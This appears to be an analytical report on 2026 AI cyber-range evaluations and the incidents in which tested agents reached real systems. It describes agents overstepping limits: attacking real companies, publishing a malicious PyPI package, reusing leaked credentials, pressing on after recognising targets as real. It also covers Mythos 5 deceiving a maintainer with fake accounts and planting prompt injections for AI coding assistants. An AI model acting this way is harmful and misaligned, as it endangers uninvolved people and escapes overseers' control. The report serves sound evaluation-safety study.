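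The researchers then repeated some of the scenarios with a second agent that closed weaknesses, looked for intruders and responded during the attack. They tried three arrangements on MHBench: one defender on a machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through, one defender on every machine, and one defender with administrator access to the whole network. With the most effective arrangement, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none on both a six-machine network and a 30-machine network.

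On the professional ranges, the defender's effect depended on the scenario. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker captured all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of captured machines by 45%, from 11 of 13 to about six. An intruder who controls six machines can still do a lot of damage.

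The paper's summary compares attacker success of 41–100% on static ranges with 0–55% on defended ones. Comparisons within a scenario are better evidence, because these figures cover different sets of scenarios and mix results counted in flags with results counted in machines. Even within a scenario, a score of zero might mean that the defender had only delayed the attacker, since runs on MHBench ended after 60 minutes. The defenders also closed weaknesses, and closing the right one can end the attack on a range where weaknesses were planted. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would evade a security team that had missed the same weakness.

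The researchers also used alias2-mini, a smaller model, as a defender in the company scenario. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 in the same role, and it removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. A company that counts on its monitoring to offset the danger shown by a range score should also test how well it responds to alerts.

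Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because better models strengthen both sides. This may be right, but it assumes that each advance helps attack and defence about equally. Scores also become harder to compare over time, since a lower score for an attacker could just mean the defender improved. To measure a trend, an evaluator would need to keep one defender fixed and add newer ones alongside it. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others for CYBER RANGES, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

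AgentCyberRange, a set of eight ranges, provides evidence from a Fudan University group with no such product to sell. Some of its ranges include honeypots, decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any contact is a sign of an intruder. Liu and colleagues found that agents under defensive pressure triggered these honeypots and left other warning signals. The agents could also alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. But results varied between repeated runs, and long chains of actions often broke down. The group concluded in June 2026 that the systems it had tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

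Zero Energy has made the part of that conclusion about long chains out of date, but not the part about noise, because no security team was there to act on the alarms the Astra models set off. Evaluators could learn more from existing ranges by reporting how many runs finished without triggering an alarm that a competent team would have acted on.

### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a direct measurement of evasion. The company compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tests:

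| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-stage scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra did much better at carrying out long operations but hardly any better at avoiding detection. If this holds more widely, scores on undefended ranges have been rising faster than the danger to well-defended companies. The evidence is thin, though, because the last three rows together cover only 22 challenges, and the evasion score may rest on a handful of them.

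Irregular also tested the models on FrontierCyber, a collection of challenges built on real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Astra found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. Such results help answer the objection that agents succeed on ranges only because someone has planted the weaknesses.

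Even real software can be an easier target in a test than in use. Astra also found a weakness in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had disabled the browser's own sandbox. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second weakness to escape that sandbox and take over the browser.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not observe successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This finding seems to conflict with AISI's statement that the Astra models took over a hardened network. It is also relevant to OpenAI's decision to place the model at its Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions for that level, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can develop working attacks of all severity levels on previously unknown weaknesses in many hardened, real and critical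 systems, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The disagreement depends largely on what "hardened" means, and Irregular's assessment doesn't define it. If a well-configured network counts as hardened even with some protections off and no security team, Zero Energy supports the claim that the second condition is met. Someone who thinks a hardened network needs current updates, every protection switched on and people responding to alerts would not accept it as proof. The looser definition seems sensible for a developer choosing safeguards, because waiting for an attack on a fully defended system would leave little time to act. A company assessing its own defences needs to know which protections the test left out.

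### One defended company, or many possible targets

A completion rate from an undefended range probably overestimates the risk to a well-defended company. It may also overstate the model's ability if the agent found a shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions. Evaluators should read the transcripts of successful runs before treating those runs as evidence of skill.

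Other features of the tests lower scores. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. On Zero Energy, which ran offline, the agents couldn't download other tools, look up recently published weaknesses or write to an employee. They also had no human to help when they got stuck. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The results are a fair minimum for the models' skill under those conditions, but not for their success against a company with active defenders or in an attack that starts outside the network.

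AISI had the safeguards switched off for its tests. Most criminals can't arrange that for a model that its developer controls, but this protection may not last long. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment, and AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Haigh expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

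Attackers can also choose among many targets. If an agent had a 2% chance of breaking into each of 200 companies, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed against four on average and against at least one with a probability of 98%. At $168 per attempt, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the campaign would cost about $34,000 in tokens. Real outcomes would not be independent, because companies share software and a method that works on one may work on others. A score can therefore be a serious warning for a whole country even if it is weak evidence about one well-run company. Help Net Security reports Haigh's assessment that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

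## Tests with open internet access: the UK institute's July 2026 incident

AISI ran Zero Energy offline, but in a July 2026 evaluation it gave agents open internet access. Some of them used it against people unconnected to the test.

### Sealed, restricted or open networks

If the evaluator seals the Larkfield Seeds network, the agent can reach only the two servers and use only the tools already on its desktop. The evaluator could instead approve a few outside destinations, such as a server that stores common security programs. With open access, the agent can visit any website, create accounts and write to strangers.

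AISI gave the agents open internet access in July so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Without that access, an agent can look weaker than it is. An agent that knows how to break into the records server but lacks the right program will fail the test, yet it might succeed for a criminal who has that program.

An evaluator can meet much of this need by installing tools beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did for AgentCyberRange. Live access matters more for information that nobody could have supplied in advance, such as a weakness published the day before.

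Open internet access lets an agent reach real people and organisations. They never agreed to take part, and the evaluator has no right to authorise attacks on them. Open access can also make scores misleading, because an agent that finds a published solution gets the same score as one that works out the attack.

Approving destinations one by one is a compromise. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del* describes Ava Callegari's proposal that evaluators widen access in stages. They would start with simulated networks, copies of real services and invented targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions.

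An approved site can still be dangerous if the agent can post to it. Much of the worst behaviour in July took place on GitHub, which would be an obvious choice for an approved list because it hosts many security tools. An agent that could only download from GitHub, or from a copy of it, could not have created accounts there or argued with anyone.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, which it also considers unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its agents use a stored collection of web pages instead. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

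Even a short list of permitted connections is hard to secure. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. When the company had agents look for weaknesses in these services, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of them. OpenAI has since patched its software and tightened the restrictions.

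For most capability tests, a stored copy of the web and a good set of tools seem a better starting point than the live internet. They make the tests somewhat less realistic but avoid putting outsiders at risk.

### A disputed common practice

AISI describes its July settings, with internet access on and the classifiers off, as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticized them the day after AISI disclosed the incident, saying he was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents had started attacking real targets.

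Willison has a point about the network. The virtual machines in which AISI ran the agents kept them away from the institute's other systems but did not protect the public. "Entirely unsurprising" is harder to accept, because AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. Still, anyone planning more than a hundred long runs should prepare for a few to go badly wrong.

The claim of common practice is more convincing for the classifiers than for open internet access. Irregular, for example, had intended to run its tests of OpenAI models offline, though they led to another incident that summer. AISI says internet access is standard in its cyber testing, but also that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Both statements can be true if the "other" evaluations were mostly outside cybersecurity. Either way, the institute knew how to restrict a network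 and had decided not to do so here. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time.

### The evaluation and its instructions

The evaluation ran from 25 to 28 July and compared a new range with an existing one. AISI made 122 runs with seven models: 43 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 with the other five models.

OpenAI (2026) gives the most specific public description of the instructions, in a post about outside partners' tests of its models. The prompt told agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It listed the networks to attack and several systems that were out of scope.

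AISI's summary puts more weight on what the prompt left out. The prompt set no limits on internet use and did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or help). The two accounts are compatible, since an agent that read the prompt carefully would have known which networks to attack but found no explicit rule about anything outside them.

OpenAI makes the boundary sound clearer than it was. It describes the agents as authorised to attack the simulated networks but not to interact with systems outside them. Taken literally, that would have ruled out downloading tools, which was one reason the agents were given internet access. The evaluators must have meant that agents could use outside services but not attack or deceive anyone through them. An agent could work that out, and in most runs none of them broke this rule, but the evaluators could also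 have written it down.

Naming a few forbidden systems can mislead an agent, which may infer that everything else is allowed. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) questioned Mythos 5 about one of the people it had targeted. In fewer than 1% of its answers, the model took his absence from the list of exclusions as a sign that he was part of the exercise. No list of exclusions can name everyone on the internet, so evaluators would do better to state what is allowed and forbid everything else.

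AISI also made a mistake that OpenAI's post does not mention. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended scope. This may have encouraged some of the behaviour, although it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

### The attempt on an open-source project

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. It targeted an open-source project on GitHub, where anyone can read the code and propose changes but a maintainer decides which to accept.

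The agent picked this project by mistake. It had searched the internet for words connected with the range's setting, and the project seemed to match. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent mistook two real software developers for legitimate targets because keywords and network records happened to match. Something similar could happen to the agent at Larkfield Seeds if it searched for seed companies and found a real one. On a sealed network, an agent making the same mistake could not have reached a real target.

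Mythos 5 then submitted a change containing hidden malicious code and used fake identities to press for approval. According to Willison, the main diagram in AISI's technical report includes emails to both maintainers from invented people and five file transfers. Mythos 5 was trying to get the maintainers, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

An outsider noticed the danger. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and the project as myNetwork. When Demir warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to contradict him. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

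The agent's recorded reasoning, in a summary that Willison reproduces, shows that it planned this and intended to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account later publicly thanked the second for its independent check. The sequence in the diagram spans 34.5 hours, so it involved more than a single bad decision.

Planning to deceive someone doesn't prove that the agent thought the person was real, because an agent that believed it was dealing with a simulated character might hide its second account in the same way. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and could not say with confidence what the agent had understood.

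In the follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues confirm that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", and the automatic summaries of its earlier work used similar language, so after each summary the agent continued from a description that was already wrong. The researchers also judged that many of the model's stated reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were invalid, so the mistake does not excuse much of its behavior.

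Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying that it had never before seen "deception of this severity" against a real person in the real world without prompting. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these evaluations as they ran. In August it was still checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Messages for other AI systems

Mythos 5 aimed some of the material it left online at other AI systems. It tried prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text so that an AI system that reads it will carry them out. One text looked like an ordinary bug report but contained instructions for AI coding assistants. Another, addressed to the next AI agent that read it, imitated an automated notice and falsely stated that the change had been approved.

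These messages put even careful maintainers at risk. A maintainer who would never run a stranger's code might still ask a coding assistant to go through new bug reports, and the assistant might follow an instruction that the maintainer never saw.

An agent also wrote openly to other agents working on the same challenge. It offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind, some of which later agents used. AISI describes this as collaboration between independent agents. The public evidence shows agents leaving useful material and later agents using it, which requires much less coordination than a shared plan.

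Even so, an agent could benefit from another's work, including work by a different company's model. Anyone who found the public messages could also read them, so a criminal could in principle have used the same accounts.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions took place in one run. OpenAI reports that the model used a GitHub access credential that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. That agent was very probably Mythos 5, since AISI attributed all the other unsanctioned actions to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to find out whether a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub or another update service. It also tried to get around limits on accounts and requests, and registered accounts with outside companies.

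In the other action, the model exposed a server inside its own test environment to the public internet. The server held attack code for a known weakness in software on the range. The arrangement did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The server disappeared when the evaluation ended.

GPT-5.6 Sol used real services, but it was still trying to attack the simulated network, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to get real people to run malicious code. AISI had good grounds for treating both models' conduct as unsanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol had used other people's accounts and services when the task did not require it, and had put attack code where outsiders could in principle reach it. But its conduct was much less serious than Mythos 5's, and counting each model's actions does not show that difference.

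AISI's public summary also obscures the difference by describing all ten affected runs as targeting real people and organisations. The technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes, puts it more precisely, listing 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, "including cases that targeted real people and organisations". That wording fits OpenAI's account better.

### What the count of nineteen means

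Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the 19 actions all belonged to "a few connected behaviors", and AISI traces most of them to one long line of activity by a single agent. The count depends on judgement about where one action ends and the next begins. Another investigator might count several messages to the same maintainer as one attempt or as several.

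The reuse of accounts also makes it harder to compare the models. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the abandoned credential only because another agent had left it online. Without it, the model might have found another way to act outside the range, or caused no incident. Repeating the evaluation with only one model, or in a different order, could have given a different incident count.

### Attempts, real effects and harm

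The attempted harm was considerable, since Mythos 5 tried to run malicious code on the maintainers' computers and to put it into software that other people could install. But the project seems to have been small. In one answer that Järviniemi and colleagues quote, Mythos 5 described the project's releases as having only two or three downloads each, so even a successful attack might have reached few people. The incident is more worrying as evidence of what an agent will do than for the damage it was likely to cause.

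Some of the actions had real effects. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to Willison's description of the diagram. The agents also left fake accounts and other material on GitHub, some of which breached the site's terms of service, and AISI and GitHub had to remove it.

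AISI reports that it has found no resulting real-world harm, but that depends partly on what counts as harm. Several people had to deal with false messages or malicious code, and an account falsely presented as independent publicly contradicted a student who was right. AISI seems to reserve the word "harm", reasonably, for something more serious, such as a compromised computer outside a protected environment.

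The conclusion also comes from the organisation that ran the test. In August, AISI planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. By November, when Järviniemi and colleagues published their study, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for this review. Anthropic has also published an analysis. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own model's behaviour, but its analysis can add an outside view of AISI's decisions.

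### What stopped the worst attempts

AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with stopping the attack on the open-source project by catching the malicious change and refusing to approve it. SC Media adds that the warning came from Demir, who was not the maintainer. The maintainer still had to make the right decision while another account insisted that the code was safe. But the project was lucky that someone else had looked at the change, and a small project can't count on that.

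AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent from doing the same. The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour. That prevented further attempts, but by then the agents had been acting outside the test for up to three days.

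According to AISI, the agents explored their sandbox, as agents often do, but none tried to break out of it or attack the institute's systems. Mythos 5 did get around some restrictions on GitHub, but these were GitHub's, not the institute's. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to weakening the isolation when it tried to let outside systems connect to a server in its test environment. It could do this because the evaluators had allowed connections from the environment to outside systems.

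## Tests believed to be sealed that were connected to the internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In another set of incidents, which came to light between July and September 2026, the evaluators believed the agents had none. These incidents all occurred in test environments built by Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery identifies as a Tel Aviv company formerly known as Pattern Labs.

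### From a fictional company to a real one

If a wrong setting leaves the Larkfield Seeds desktop connected to the internet, most runs still stay inside the test because the agent goes straight to the records server. But suppose the records server has crashed in one run. The agent searches for Larkfield Seeds by name, finds the website of a real seed merchant with that name, and attacks it as part of the exercise.

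Besides the open connection and the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, something had to draw the agent away from the simulated network. In this case, the target didn't respond and a name led to a real system outside the simulation.

Evaluators can't easily rule out such a name collision. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but that for one scenario the check missed a little-known domain. Someone can also start using a name after the evaluator has chosen it, so Irregular now thinks evaluators need to review each scenario again before every run.

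### Opus 4.7 and the company with the matching name

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs.

Four of the six runs came from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that it could reach the real company, and broke into its systems. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three incidents. Anthropic reported in a longer assessment in September 2026 that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

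In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but didn't stop its attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The false statement about internet access explains the start of this attack better than its continuation. Once the model had identified the company as real, it had good reason to doubt the prompt's description of its surroundings. It still wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack the company, because the name matched and the exercise network led there, and Anthropic found that it almost never questioned this assumption. The model could have stopped, although it couldn't have asked anyone for guidance because no human took part in the runs.

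### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 got into real systems in a different way. Inside the simulated network, it found instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 published a malicious package there under that name, planning to wait for the fictional company to install it.

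Anthropic isn't sure whether the scenario's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible. The same plan could have been a good answer on a sealed network with a simulated registry.

The model took 1,881 actions in this run. It reached the real internet at about the 30th, settled on its plan by about the 70th and published the package at around the 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to open an account on PyPI, which led it to look for an email provider, then a phone number, then money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation.

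The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

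The number 15 is a poor measure of the damage the package did, because these systems existed to run suspicious software. But the agent had no control over who installed the package, and an ordinary programmer could have installed it during that hour.

Mythos 5 considered early on whether its surroundings were real. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. The model never reversed this conclusion, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the model's stated belief as the explanation for its actions, but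 by September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

Readers can check more of this incident than of the others because Anthropic has published the transcript. The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that an outsider using the name Boyd had also identified the package, apparently about a month before describing it in a post on 6 September.

### The research model that stopped

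The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). When the model couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and used well-known techniques to break into one company's internet-facing application.

This model spent a significant amount of time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, but concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It later found that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

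The model had already broken in when it stopped, so stopping only limited the damage. It may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the continuations.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic noted in July that this would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. It cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more tests to be confident.

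That caution is justified, because the models faced different scenarios and different evidence. Opus 4.7 found a company with exactly the name it was looking for, while the research model found a cloud account that plainly didn't belong. Opus 4.7 might have stopped if it had found the cloud account. To compare the models fairly, an evaluator would have to put each of them through the same scenario many times and also count the runs in which an agent noticed the open connection and left it alone, which a search for break-ins would miss.

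### What the review found and what it missed

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The chance that a connected agent will attack somebody cannot be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic has not published how many of the runs were connected. The rate among connected runs would be 1% if there were 600 of them and 0.01% if there were 60,000.

The review was also incomplete. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

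CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. The model realised this and tried to quit eight times, but a faulty setting kept the run going. It then looked for other ways to complete the task and found a third party's machine. Believing the machine was part of the exercise, the model broke in with a password it had found, changed settings to make access easier and read someone's personal information. The run ended only when the model reached its usage limit.

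The agent was right to try to quit an impossible task, and the incident was partly a failure of the test software, which didn't let the agent end the run. That failure doesn't excuse the break-in, because the agent could still have done nothing. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others but doesn't consider it more severe.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a useful but limited check on the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

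The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody noticed any of the incidents at the time, and the one from January went undiscovered for about seven months.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed a case on 4 August that closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. One model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness. According to OpenAI, Irregular's investigation indicates that the model also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

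OpenAI doesn't name the model or report whether it ever suspected that the website was real. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post mentions GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with AISI's evaluation.

Meta's case became public the next day. Meta said in a statement carried by The News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag evaluation. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's short statement does not show what the model thought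 it was attacking.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* relays details first reported by the Wall Street Journal. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini got into the real company's systems by guessing a password. In the other two, it searched the web for the target's name, found public repositories containing other companies' credentials and used them.

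Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Gemini believed the sites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, drawing on the Guardian, adds that, according to Google, Gemini stopped when it realised the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

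If this is accurate, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. Like Anthropic's research model, it still stopped only after getting in. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with a Claude model that carried on after realising it had reached real companies. That description fits Opus 4.7 but not the research model. Without a transcript from Google, outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was when Gemini stopped, or how long it took to act on it.

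### How much the cases have in common

The table brings together what the companies and press reports have made public about each case.

| Model | Did a name match something real? | Was the intended target out of reach? | Did the agent stop by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes, or hard to reach | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Only after the agent published the package | Not reported | No |
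| Anthropic's research model | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Yes | No, after failing to quit earlier |
| OpenAI's unnamed model | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini | Yes, in one of three break-ins | Not reported | Yes, according to Google |

In every case, Irregular's environment had an internet connection that the test was not supposed to have. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's on 30 July concern the same underlying issue. A spokesperson later said the same about Google's case, according to ETV Bharat.

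The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. The instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the agent would find it. Most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real domain with the same name. One agent also went to a website with a similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

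This scenario fits the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases well, and it also fits Gemini's guessed password. Gemini's other two break-ins resemble the detour to the similarly named site, although Irregular mentions only one. Meta's link to the scenario depends on Irregular's account, because Meta's own statement doesn't mention a matching name.

Anthropic says, however, that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so a single scenario can't explain them all. Irregular says it is mainly discussing the Opus 4.7 incident, and the two accounts are compatible if its claim covers only that incident and the cases that other developers disclosed later. But a reader could easily conclude that one unlucky name caused every incident. Removing the scenario with that name would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package or the research model from scanning 9,000 targets,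 whereas closing the internet connection would have prevented both.

The public accounts also do not make clear why the connection was open. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says that the access was unintentional, that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, and that it will document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. Irregular may have run some tests online and others offline, with each company assuming the other knew which were which, but no published account confirms this.

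Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objected that Irregular's post gives no dates and names nobody responsible for the corrections. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The objection is fair. Irregular's account is the only one that covers several developers, so judging whether the incidents shared a cause relies heavily on a company that has an interest in having had one problem instead of several.

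Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real domain lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This argument is convincing about capabilities but not about behaviour, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations in the 48 to 72 hours it has for testing before a model's release. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 independent simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Even a rate this low can therefore be too high for an evaluator that tests several developers' models.

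### Why a real system can pass for a simulated one

Evaluators make ranges realistic because they would learn little about what an agent could do to a real company from a range that looks fake. An agent should therefore expect a range to have plausible websites, staff names, login pages and even a simulated internet. Finding these on a real network gives it hardly any reason to think the network is real.

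A convincing login page is weak evidence that a company is real if most simulated companies have one too. Suppose an agent trusts its prompt and puts the chance that a company is real at 1% before finding such a page. If every real company and 90% of simulated companies have one, the chance rises only to 1.1% under Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability.

Next, the agent finds that the machine belongs to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. If this would be true of every real target but only one in twenty simulated ones, the chance that the target is real rises to about 18%. Another independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 82%. An agent that explains away each clue and returns to 1% will never conclude that the target is real, however many clues it finds. Mythos 5's reasoning looked much like that of such an agent.

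More realistic ranges make it harder for a model to tell a test from the real internet. If evaluators also started to imitate unrelated cloud accounts, finding such accounts would be much weaker evidence that a network is real. The most useful clues are things that would be expensive or pointless to fake, such as a working payment service or thousands of unrelated companies. The research model found evidence of this kind and still concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, which nobody would build for a capture-the-flag exercise.

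Unfamiliar details are poor evidence of whether an environment is real or staged. Mythos 5 took the year 2026 as a sign that its environment was staged, probably because its training data contained little about that year. But models often run long after their training data ends, so real systems will routinely contain dates, companies and software that are not in that data.

An agent doesn't need to be sure that a target is real before it stops. If it continued whenever the chance was 18%, it would attack a real company nearly one time in five, while stopping unnecessarily would waste one of the evaluator's runs. It seems reasonable to expect an agent to stop, or at least look for better evidence, well before the chance reaches 50%.

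The evaluator can make the mistake less likely by not giving the agent false assurances. If the prompt had not mentioned internet access and the agent had started from a 20% chance that the company was real, the same login page and cloud account would have raised its estimate to about 85% instead of 18%. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently around real systems if the prompt had said it had internet access, and probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

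## The Hugging Face intrusion and its independent investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environment, whereas the agents in Irregular's tests had used internet connections that were already open. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 separate tasks rather than a range. In each task, the agent is given a weakness in a piece of software and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. The case still belongs with the range incidents because the agents escaped isolation and outside researchers then examined over a thousand of their transcripts.

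### From OpenAI's test to Hugging Face's servers

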